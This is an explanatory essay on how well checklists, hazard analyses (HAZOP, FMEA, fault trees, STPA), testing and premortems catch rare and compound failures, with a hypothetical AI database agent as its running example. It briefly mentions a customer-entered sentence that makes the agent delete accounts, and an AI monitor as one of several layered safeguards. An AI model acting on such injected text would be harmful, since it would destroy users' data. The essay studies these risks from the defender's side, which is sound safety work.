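# Do checklists and hazard reviews catch rare, compound failures before AI systems are deployed?

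## What checklists and hazard reviews are, and what counts as a rare or compound failure

A checklist is a fixed list of items to do or confirm before proceeding. A hazard review is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before the system goes into use. Airline crews and surgical teams use checklists, engineers of aircraft and chemical plants use hazard reviews, and researchers have urged AI companies to adopt both. An AI developer could use them before releasing a new system, or before the system takes an action that is hard to undo. Ordinary testing tends to reveal ordinary mistakes, but it often misses failures that are very rare or that happen only when several conditions coincide. It is not obvious whether a checklist or a hazard review would catch those failures.

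Suppose a company that sells subscriptions lets an AI agent change its customer database. The agent is a program built on a language model, and it issues commands as well as writing text. Support staff type requests such as "merge the duplicate accounts", and the agent turns each request into a database command. If a command would touch more than 100 records, a staff member must approve it first. Every night a separate program copies the database and keeps the copy for seven days.

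### Two forms of checklist

Before an engineer switches on an AI agent, she has to make a backup, restrict the agent's permissions and activate the approval step. She could read each item on a list and do it before reading the next. Degani and Wiener (1990) call this a do-list in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA. Or she could do all the work from memory and then go through the list with a colleague. The colleague reads each item aloud, they both look at the setting, and the engineer states what it is. This is the challenge-response method, though Degani and Wiener think "challenge-verification-response" would be more accurate, since checking the setting is the point of the method.

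Most of the airlines they describe favour challenge-response or a mixture of the two. Under the usual pattern in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 120-71B* (2017), pilots configure the aircraft from memory in a sequence called a flow, then run a checklist. The checklist covers only some of the same items, chiefly the most critical ones and those that confirm the flow went correctly.

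The two forms provide different amounts of redundancy. With challenge-response, the crew sets up the aircraft and then checks it, with two people watching each other throughout. A do-list still involves two people, but there is no second pass. Degani and Wiener point out that a mistake can then easily go unnoticed if the sequence is interrupted. If a phone call takes our engineer away after the third item and she resumes at the fifth, no later step will bring her back to the fourth.

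In either form, someone has to choose the items beforehand. "Backup: completed" is a useful line, but it won't lead anyone to ask whether seven days is long enough to keep a copy. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could take from other industries, uses "checklist" more loosely, for any standardized questionnaire with open or closed questions. That definition includes open questions such as "How could this agent lose records?", which are really very short hazard reviews.

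### What a hazard review adds

A hazard review adds a search for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe hazard analysis as identifying the circumstances, in a system's environment and requirements taken together, that could lead to harm. The environment matters because an agent that could cause harm in a live database endangers nobody when it works on a scratch copy. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) separates this search from risk assessment, the later step in which engineers estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is.

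The search for hazards also has to be repeated, because safeguards introduce hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Once engineers add it, they must consider what happens when it fails. In the database example, once the company adds an approval step, it must consider that an employee who approves forty commands a day may stop reading them.

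Engineers have many methods for this work. Four of them recur throughout the debate about AI.

In a **HAZOP** (hazard and operability study), a team states what each part of a design should do, then uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to identify possible deviations. If the agent is supposed to change the records named in a request, "no" could mean that it reports a change that never reached the database, "more" that it changes 40,000 records instead of 400, and "late" that the change arrives after the month's invoices have gone out. For each deviation, the team notes possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

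An **FMEA** (failure mode and effects analysis) is a table of a system's components, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure. One row might cover a nightly backup program that stops halfway, leaving no complete copy of that day's changes. A variant called FMECA covers only failures that can lead to a critical loss. Because the analyst considers one component at a time, the table includes a combination of failures, such as a failed backup in the same week as a mistaken bulk deletion, only if someone thinks to add it.

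A **fault tree** starts from an accident, here the permanent loss of many customer records, and the analyst works back to its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. Permanent loss needs a wrongful deletion AND no usable copy. The deletion needs a bad command AND a mistaken approval. The copy could be missing because the backup program has been failing for a week OR because nobody noticed the deletion until the eighth day. The analyst can then identify the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the accident, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has two, each consisting of a bad command, a mistaken approval, and either failing backups or a week's delay in noticing the deletion. Fault trees therefore suit combined failures well, as long as somebody has thought of every contributing cause.

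**STPA** (system-theoretic process analysis) treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, assume that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among parts none of which has failed, as well as from breakdowns. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent, and where the system ends and its environment begins.
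2. Model the control structure: who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback returns.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Identify the loss scenarios, meaning the ways in which those actions could come about.

The presentation *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. A necessary command is not given, a harmful command is given, a potentially safe command is given too early or too late, or the control stops too soon or continues too long. In the database example, one unsafe action would be that the agent gives the delete command while the account belongs to a paying customer. The analyst then asks how that could happen. A controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, and that picture can be wrong. Suppose the billing team marks an account "closed" when the customer has settled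 an invoice, but the agent treats "closed" as meaning that the customer has left. The agent would then delete paying customers' accounts even though the database works, the billing team follows its own rules, and the agent does what the request asked.

Slides on the website of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, sort the methods by the kinds of problems they cover. They place FMEA with failures that are not dangerous, fault trees and HAZOP with failures that are, and only STPA with dangers that involve no failure. This seems to understate what HAZOP and FMEA cover, since a HAZOP deviation such as "more" can arise with every part in working order, and an FMEA can turn up a dangerous breakdown. The slides classify the methods by purpose, and how many real hazards analysts find with each is a separate empirical question.

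### Safety cases and release reviews

Once a team has listed hazards and safeguards, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the database, the top claim might be that the agent will not cause permanent loss of customer records while it handles support requests. Narrower claims support it (every bulk command reaches a person; staff can restore the backups), and evidence such as the log of the last successful restore supports those. Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer the broader term "assurance case", want authors to include their doubts in the argument, and call these doubts defeaters. An example is "Nobody has tried a restore since the database moved to new servers". Before the case is finished, its authors must either refute this defeater or openly accept it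 as a remaining risk.

A release review is a decision, based on stated evidence, about whether an AI model may move to wider use. At an AI developer, it belongs after testing and before each expansion of access, for example from the company's own staff to paying customers. If the developer writes a safety case, that is part of the evidence. Koessler and Schuett recommend risk assessments before both training and deployment. They cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that companies aiming at human-level AI should carry out pre-deployment risk assessments.

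The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which databases its customers will connect to it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developer of each application, in this case the subscription company, must do the hazard analysis for that application.

### Four kinds of failure that people confuse

A **rare failure** is one so infrequent that ordinary testing or experience will probably not show it. In the simplest case, it has a single cause. For example, an agent might misread "do not delete" as "delete" once in a million requests. A company that sends it 200 requests a day would wait nearly fourteen years, on average, to see this happen. If 5,000 such companies use the same agent, it happens about once a day somewhere. Rarity therefore depends on how much use a person observes, and a widely used AI model gets far more use than any tester can supply.

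A **compound failure** requires two or more conditions to occur together, each tolerable alone. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Both the device and the ferries had worked as intended. A compound failure is rare only if its conditions seldom occur together. This one was not statistically rare, because it was more or less certain once rental cars with the device were on board.

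By Leveson and Thomas's account, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander had the same form. Sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements left it out. Separately, the software engineers had started the program early to even out the processor's load. The program treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

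A **common-cause failure** occurs when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Suppose the approval step and the backup program log in to the database with the same password, and the password expires. Backups stop, and the approval step approves every command because its programmers wrote it to do so when it cannot connect. This looks like a compound failure, which requires several events, but the password expiring was the only event.

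If each safeguard is down one day in 100 and the two fail independently, both are down one day in 10,000. If the shared password accounts for half of each safeguard's failures, both are down at least one day in 200, which is fifty times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume two components fail independently, even when they have built them separately to make them diverse. Leveson and Thomas describe a closely related case from 2013, in which a malfunctioning lithium-ion battery on an airliner produced smoke and also shut off power to the valves that should have directed the smoke outside.

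Unlike the other categories, a **failure nobody had imagined** is defined by what the reviewers knew, regardless of how it happens. It might be rare or frequent, and might have one cause or five. For example, a customer might enter a sentence in the name field that the agent takes as an instruction to delete accounts. Security specialists know this kind of attack well, but it is still unimagined for the company's review team if nobody on the team knows about it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish true unknowns from known threats that people considered incredible or ignored for some other reason. The two are easy to confuse after an accident. A better search might have found the unknown threat, whereas people had already found the dismissed threat and the problem was how they responded to it.

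### Finding a fault, preventing an omission, preparing a response

A check can "work" in at least three ways. One line on the company's list is "confirm that last night's backup completed". If the engineer knew she had to make a backup but would otherwise have forgotten, the line has prevented an omission. If the backup ran but she sees in the log that it stopped at 60%, she has found a fault she did not know about. If the company uses the occasion to practise a restore and decide who may cut off the agent's access at night, the check has prepared people to respond.

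Cockpit checklists serve mainly to prevent omissions. The FAA describes the checklist as a memory aid that helps ensure pilots do not overlook or forget critical items. It is more guarded about whether checklists help find faults, and warns that crew members may see what they expect to see rather than what the instrument shows. Airlines prepare for emergencies and malfunctions with a separate abnormal checklist. Degani and Wiener write that this checklist is meant to guide the crew's memory, make sure they take all the critical actions, reduce differences between pilots and help them coordinate under stress.

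Unlike the other two services, preparation can help directly against failures nobody imagined. Staff who can shut the agent out within a minute and restore yesterday's records do not need to have foreseen why it began deleting them. Preventing omissions helps with compound failures less directly. A checklist that keeps the backup running can prevent a failure that requires a missing backup, even if the checklist's author never thought of that combination.

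Researchers measure how well people find faults by the detection rate, the share of the faults present that a check finds. Nobody knows how many faults a working system contains, so researchers often plant known ones, called seeded faults, to see whether the check finds them. If reviewers find six of ten seeded faults, the detection rate is 60%, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody could think of planting. A low rate can result from honest error, as with the pilot who looks and misperceives. It can also result from ritual compliance, which means completing a check in form without the looking or thinking it was meant to prompt, as when an engineer answers "backup, checked" with her eyes on the next line.

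No single body of evidence covers all three services or all four kinds of failure. Experiments with seeded faults measure how well people find faults. Observers in cockpits and operating theatres can watch for skipped steps, but they will seldom be present for a rare failure. A fall in deaths after surgeons adopt a checklist might come from one or more of the services. Researchers who compare hazard-analysis methods count the hazards each team lists, but do not test whether anyone would respond well to them. Accident inquiries describe compound and unimagined failures in more detail than any experiment, but investigators start with failures that got through, so they cannot count the ones a review stopped.

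## Why rare and combined failures are hard to list and to test for

Suppose the subscription company's engineers try to list everything that could contribute to a permanent loss of customer records. They come up with forty conditions, which make a long but manageable checklist. For example, the nightly backup has stopped, the employee who approves commands is tired, a request is ambiguous, or the billing team uses a word differently from the support team.

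Compound failures need two or more conditions at once, though, so the engineers also have to consider combinations. Each condition can pair with 39 others, and since this counts every pair twice, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The same reasoning gives 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples and 91,390 sets of four. At one minute each, the pairs would take 13 hours, the triples about four working weeks, and the sets of four about nine months. These counts also leave out timing. A backup that fails before a deletion does more damage than one that fails after it, and four events can happen in 24 different orders.

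In a hazard review, people avoid most of this work by discarding combinations that could not cause harm. With a fault tree, for instance, they start from the lost records and keep only the conditions that could lead to that loss. But they have to judge which combinations are harmless, which is hard when each condition is tolerable alone.

### Testing combinations without testing all of them

Software testers have a good reply to these numbers, which is that very few conditions are enough to trigger most known software faults. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects data on six kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger with no more than the stated number of conditions.

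| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

The collision-avoidance figures come from seeded faults and the rest from faults that arose naturally. No failure in the table needed more than six conditions. A reviewer would have been unlikely to guess the medical fault that needed four conditions. It required that the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump's time was unchanged and the battery was charged (Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and colleagues, 2009, *Combinatorial Software Testing*).

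These figures matter because one test can cover many combinations at once. In our example, a bad command, a mistaken approval and a failing backup together destroy records. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes eight possible tests. Four are enough to cover every pair, meaning that for any two conditions, all four possibilities (both, neither, only the first, only the second) appear in at least one test. One of the four tests has none of the conditions, and each of the others has two present and the third absent. Testers call such a set a covering array. None of these four tests has all three conditions present, so this array would miss the failure the company fears.

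To catch a failure that depends on three settings, testers need an array of tests that covers every triple. Ten on/off settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. They contain 120 triples, each with eight arrangements, so there are 960 combinations to cover. Each test gives all ten settings a value and therefore covers 120 combinations. Eight tests would be enough if none overlapped, but the array Kuhn and colleagues print has 13. The reduction is greater in larger systems. With 34 settings, 33 tests cover every triple, whereas testing every arrangement would take about 17 billion. Covering larger combinations takes more tests, and each extra condition multiplies the number roughly by the number of values a setting can take.

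The method also seems to work in practice. Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and colleagues report ten commercial projects in which one team chose tests by hand and another used a tool to cover all pairs. The teams with the tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. The co-author who ran the comparison heads a company that sells such tools, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

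The evidence for the six-condition ceiling has gaps. The medical figures rest on 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the fault. A fault that needs eight conditions may also never have occurred, and so would not appear in any records. Kuhn and his co-authors suggest that as testers remove the easy faults, the remaining ones may need more conditions. However, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that failures in products already on the market were, if anything, easier to trigger than those in software still under development. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the approach "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it cannot guarantee finding every defect.

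### Why AI inputs fit badly

According to the 2004 paper, testing all small combinations is as good as testing everything only if each setting has a small number of distinct values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. An AI agent meets neither condition. There are endless ways to write an ambiguous request, and an agent may handle one and fail on the next, so "the request is ambiguous" is not a simple on/off setting. How the agent handles a request can also depend on everything earlier in the conversation.

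Testers of ordinary software handle large ranges by dividing them into classes and assuming that every value in a class behaves alike, which is a dangerous assumption for a neural network. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four small open-weight models 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded the photograph in five ways, such as blur, and the text of the question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That gives 20 × 20 = 400 combinations per question. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original inputs and under each of the 40 single changes.

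The two Qwen models in the study each failed between 26% and 29% of these apparently safe questions under at least one combination. But fewer than 0.6% of the combined runs failed, so an average score would have looked excellent. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question contained a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" with both changes at once.

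Covering arrays did poorly here. With 25 tests per question, they found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, compared with 65–68% for testing the strongest damage first and about 80% for testing first where other models had failed. The arrays covered every pair among four factors (type of image damage, its strength, type of text damage, its strength), but the failures tended to depend on all four at once. Larger models may well fail less often, but an array that covers only pairs will still miss some failures that depend on four factors.

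### What a clean test record proves

Other failures have a single cause but are too rare to turn up in a test. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each request, independently of the others, it gets through *n* requests without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of that result is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

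When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such test series would have no failures.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers use the product 10 million times a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the developer can't establish that from the test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of actual use. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* for *n* trials.

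Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the rule also requires testers to draw cases at random from an accurate picture of real use, reproduce the real environment, and correctly recognise every failure. Testers can often find failures faster by choosing inputs likely to cause them, but a clean result on those inputs doesn't give the 3/*n* bound for ordinary use. Another approach is to forecast rare model behaviour statistically, which tries to extrapolate beyond the sample.

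Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy on test would run for about 1.14 million years before its first expected failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to about 114 years.

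Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how much a program's reliability would improve if engineers fixed each bug as it appeared. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

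Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress in debugging slows down. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and programmers remove them first. The remaining bugs each show up very seldom, so each takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, perhaps a worse one, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

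Airliners fly safely with software that nobody tested for a million years, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how. If engineers know only that a system ran for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours is about 50–50. If they have also studied the design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. For the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying, engineers may need confidence in only 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can provide. Experience from each year then supports confidence in the next.

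AI developers can borrow only part of this. They can run many requests in parallel, so 30 million trials are more practical for a chatbot than for a flight computer, though someone or something must still judge 30 million answers. But they lack the prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers cannot currently understand how machine learning systems work well enough to justify it, so they recommend surrounding the AI with simpler safeguards that engineers can verify.

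### Safeguards that fail together

Several mediocre safeguards can in principle combine into an excellent one. Suppose a harmful command reaches the customer database only if an automatic filter, a human approver and a second AI model that monitors the agent all miss it, and each misses 1% of such commands. If they fail independently, all three miss the same command with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

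In practice some misses will be common-cause failures, for instance when all three safeguards rely on the same mistaken label. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause shared by all of them. Suppose beta is one tenth:

- Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Independent failures of all three: 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0000007
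- Total: about 0.001

So the three safeguards fail together about once in a thousand commands, a thousand times as often as the simple multiplication suggested. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it, while halving beta would halve it. Similarly, several AI developers that share a test supplier can all end up with the same blind spot.

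The model crudely assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, when it might disable two of three, and engineers often have to guess beta. But setting beta to zero is also a guess, and a very optimistic one. Butler and Finelli made this point about a once popular plan to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The plan achieves extreme reliability only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can establish that by experiment at the levels required. By the rule of three, testers need three million clean trials of the whole arrangement to show that three safeguards fail together no more than once in a million commands, the same number they would need if they ignored the individual safeguards.

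### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems are bound to have compound failures, however careful the people who run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly and leaves little slack for anyone to step in. Small failures can therefore combine in surprising ways and run their course before anyone understands them. By "normal" Perrow meant that the accident follows from the nature of the system, not that it happens often.

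His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Workers had left valves closed on a backup water supply. A relief valve then stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had shut. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

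Perrow's theory suggests that adding more checks is unlikely to solve the problem, because every safeguard adds parts that can interact. He also doubted that an organisation could run a complex, tightly coupled system well, since complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses.

There are several good objections to Perrow's theory. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island wasn't the unforeseeable combination of failures that the theory requires. A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, and the warning never reached the operators who needed it. Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure, so an analyst can easily decide after an accident that the system had plenty of both. And the theory may cover few accidents, since Perrow himself later attributed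 the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to ordinary mismanagement. Bloomfield and Rushby list Challenger among the system failures that Perrow called normal accidents, which suggests that people now use the term loosely.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin challenged Perrow's pessimism more directly. They studied organisations, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous, complicated operations with remarkably few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" seemed to avoid the dilemma by switching between two ways of working. On a carrier, decisions follow rank in quiet periods, but when the pace rises they pass to whoever knows the job, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crews also trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings.

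This is a serious reply, but it applies only partly to rare failures. A carrier crew lands aircraft many times a day and gets immediate feedback, but nobody gets that kind of practice with an event that happens once in ten years. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, which had an apparently superb safety record. He found a worrying number of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

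### Reason's layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason offered a less fatalistic picture, now called the Swiss cheese model, which grew out of his book *Human Error* (1990). An organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, like slices of cheese. Some holes come from active failures, such as an employee approving the wrong command. Others come from latent conditions that designers or managers created long before, such as a staffing plan that gives one person too many commands to approve. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in all the layers briefly line up.

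If this is right, closing any one hole would stop the accident, so routine checks look much more promising than they do under Perrow's theory.

But the model is better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who based a system for classifying aviation accidents on it, complained that Reason had never said exactly what the holes were. An investigator can nearly always find some after an accident. A single latent condition in Reason's sense, such as a staffing decision, can open holes in several slices, so multiplying their failure rates (1% by 1% by 1%), as the picture of separate slices tempts people to do, can be misleading. Some accidents also involve no hole at all, as with the rental cars on the Washington State ferries.

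### What a checklist should be able to find

Nobody can list all the combinations, but a checklist may prevent many of them without listing them. Suppose the company puts ten of its forty conditions on a checklist, and the check reliably removes each of them. Then no combination that includes any of the ten can occur. This eliminates 345 of the 780 pairs (44%), 5,820 of the 9,880 triples (59%) and 63,985 of the 91,390 sets of four (70%). So the more conditions a failure needs, the more likely a short checklist is to prevent it.

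These percentages are based only on counting combinations, as if all were equally likely and the check were perfect. If the engineer notices a stopped backup nine times out of ten, the combinations that involve a stopped backup become ten times rarer but can still occur. The backup can also stop an hour after she confirms that it works.

The theory gives much less reason to expect checks to catch other failures. An agent that misreads one request in a million will look fine to anyone who inspects it before release. A fault shared by the safeguards can also make the check itself wrong. If an engineer reads the backup's state from a dashboard that froze when the backup did, she will tick the box, and five more items read from the same dashboard would hardly help. A checklist is also nearly useless against a failure that occurs when every condition is as it should be. For example, a ferry crew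 with a checklist item for car alarms would have confirmed that the alarms worked.

A hazard review is more likely to catch the ferry failure, because reviewers using methods such as STPA look for ways that parts could cause harm together even when each works correctly. But a team has time to discuss perhaps a few hundred of the thousands of possible combinations, and we can't calculate in advance how well people will choose them.

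## Experiments on people who search for faults and follow checklists

In an early psychology experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) tested whether people notice large gaps in a diagram of the possible reasons a car won't start.

### Noticing what a list leaves out

The researchers showed 93 students a fault tree with six main causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh branch called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch. Two smaller groups did the same with trees that left out three of the six causes. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

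Bad starters still cause car failures when the diagram leaves them out, so those failures belong under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages of all failures.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
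| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 (should be 46.8) | 22.7 (should be 61.1) |

With the first pruned tree, 39 percentage points should have moved to "all other problems", but only about 6 did. The students assigned the rest to the causes they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. This suggests that leaving hazards off a diagram in a hazard review can make a system look safer.

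The researchers then tested professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree. The second group put 21.5% under "all other problems", though the first group's answers implied it should have put 44.1% there. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about 41% of the increase they should have made in that category, while students with the same tree made 16%. Still, the groups were small, and even the mechanics did not notice most of the missing failures.

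In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) found a closely related bias even among top experts in decision analysis, whose job includes helping other people estimate probabilities.

Researchers disagree about why people underestimate the omitted causes. Fischhoff and his colleagues thought that people judge a cause to be common if it comes easily to mind, and so give too little weight to causes they don't see on the page. But the students may also have reasonably assumed that the researchers had listed all the important causes. The 2005 paper concludes that neither explanation is enough and proposes that people start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little.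 An equal share is about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, both far below the 47% or 61% that belonged under "all other problems" in the pruned trees.

In the 2000 paper, people who had to come up with many causes of failure gave less weight to "all other problems" than people who had to come up with only a few. They apparently took the difficulty of thinking of many causes as a sign that few were missing. People with more knowledge relied instead on the causes they recalled. So if the subscription company asks an inexperienced team for twenty ways to lose customer records, the team may struggle after the eighth and conclude that its list is nearly complete.

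Participants in the car experiments only estimated percentages. Nobody asked them to look for missing causes, so the experiments don't show that people are unable to find them. A reviewer who has to say what a diagram has left out might do much better.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Teams answer almost that question in a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. The leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each person alone writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about to be polite. They then take turns reading out one reason each, and the manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, there was nothing wrong with the algorithms for a military planning tool or the laptops used in the field separately, but a team member who had said nothing until then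 pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on those laptops.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that, in an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than participants who imagined that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so the experiment doesn't show that premortems make teams 30% better at predicting why projects fail, as people who recommend them often say. Klein's article turned the result into a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", and many later writers have repeated his version.

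Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 students a plan for a university lockdown during a flu outbreak and had them evaluate it in one of five ways, including a premortem. The premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group after students suggested solutions. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than students thought, and the study didn't test whether they had found the plan's real weaknesses.

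Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came much closer to testing that. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Every team got the same project, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to list risks and change the plan. Some teams used ordinary brainstorming and the others used a premortem. A panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding "black swans", in this case serious risks that the people who ran the real project had missed.

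This is probably the best evidence that changing how people search can help them find failures that others overlooked. But it comes from one scenario and at most 25 teams, and nobody has shown that the advantage is as large for software or for a project whose hidden risks are still unknown.

Premortems may also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants were more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. These were individuals working on small personal tasks, so engineers in a team may behave differently. But a team could similarly list a cloud provider outage and leave out that it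 had never tried to restore a backup.

### Missing things because they are rare

People also miss faults that they know about and are looking for, especially when those faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers in such experiments can miss 40% or more of the targets when a tenth of the pictures or fewer contain one.

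People may have seen some of the targets they missed but pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that a person who has pressed "no" forty times in a row will sometimes press it again out of habit and realise too late that there was a target. When they let people correct their previous answer, the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) offered the same correction with harder pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, and people still missed many of the rare targets. Letting people correct their answers therefore helps, but it removes only one kind of error.

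Another objection is that searchers may see just as well as before but demand more evidence before they say "yes". A simple model shows why they might. Suppose a baggage screener gives every bag a suspicion score. The scores of safe bags follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of dangerous bags follow one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. She stops each bag that scores above some threshold. If a fraction *p* of the bags are dangerous, she makes the fewest mistakes in total with

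threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

When half the bags are dangerous, her threshold is 1 and she misses 16% of the dangerous ones. When one bag in 100 is dangerous, her threshold is 3.3 and she misses 90%. Yet in 10,000 bags she makes only about 95 mistakes, 90 of them missed threats. If she kept her threshold at 1, she would miss only 16 threats but stop nearly 1,600 safe bags.

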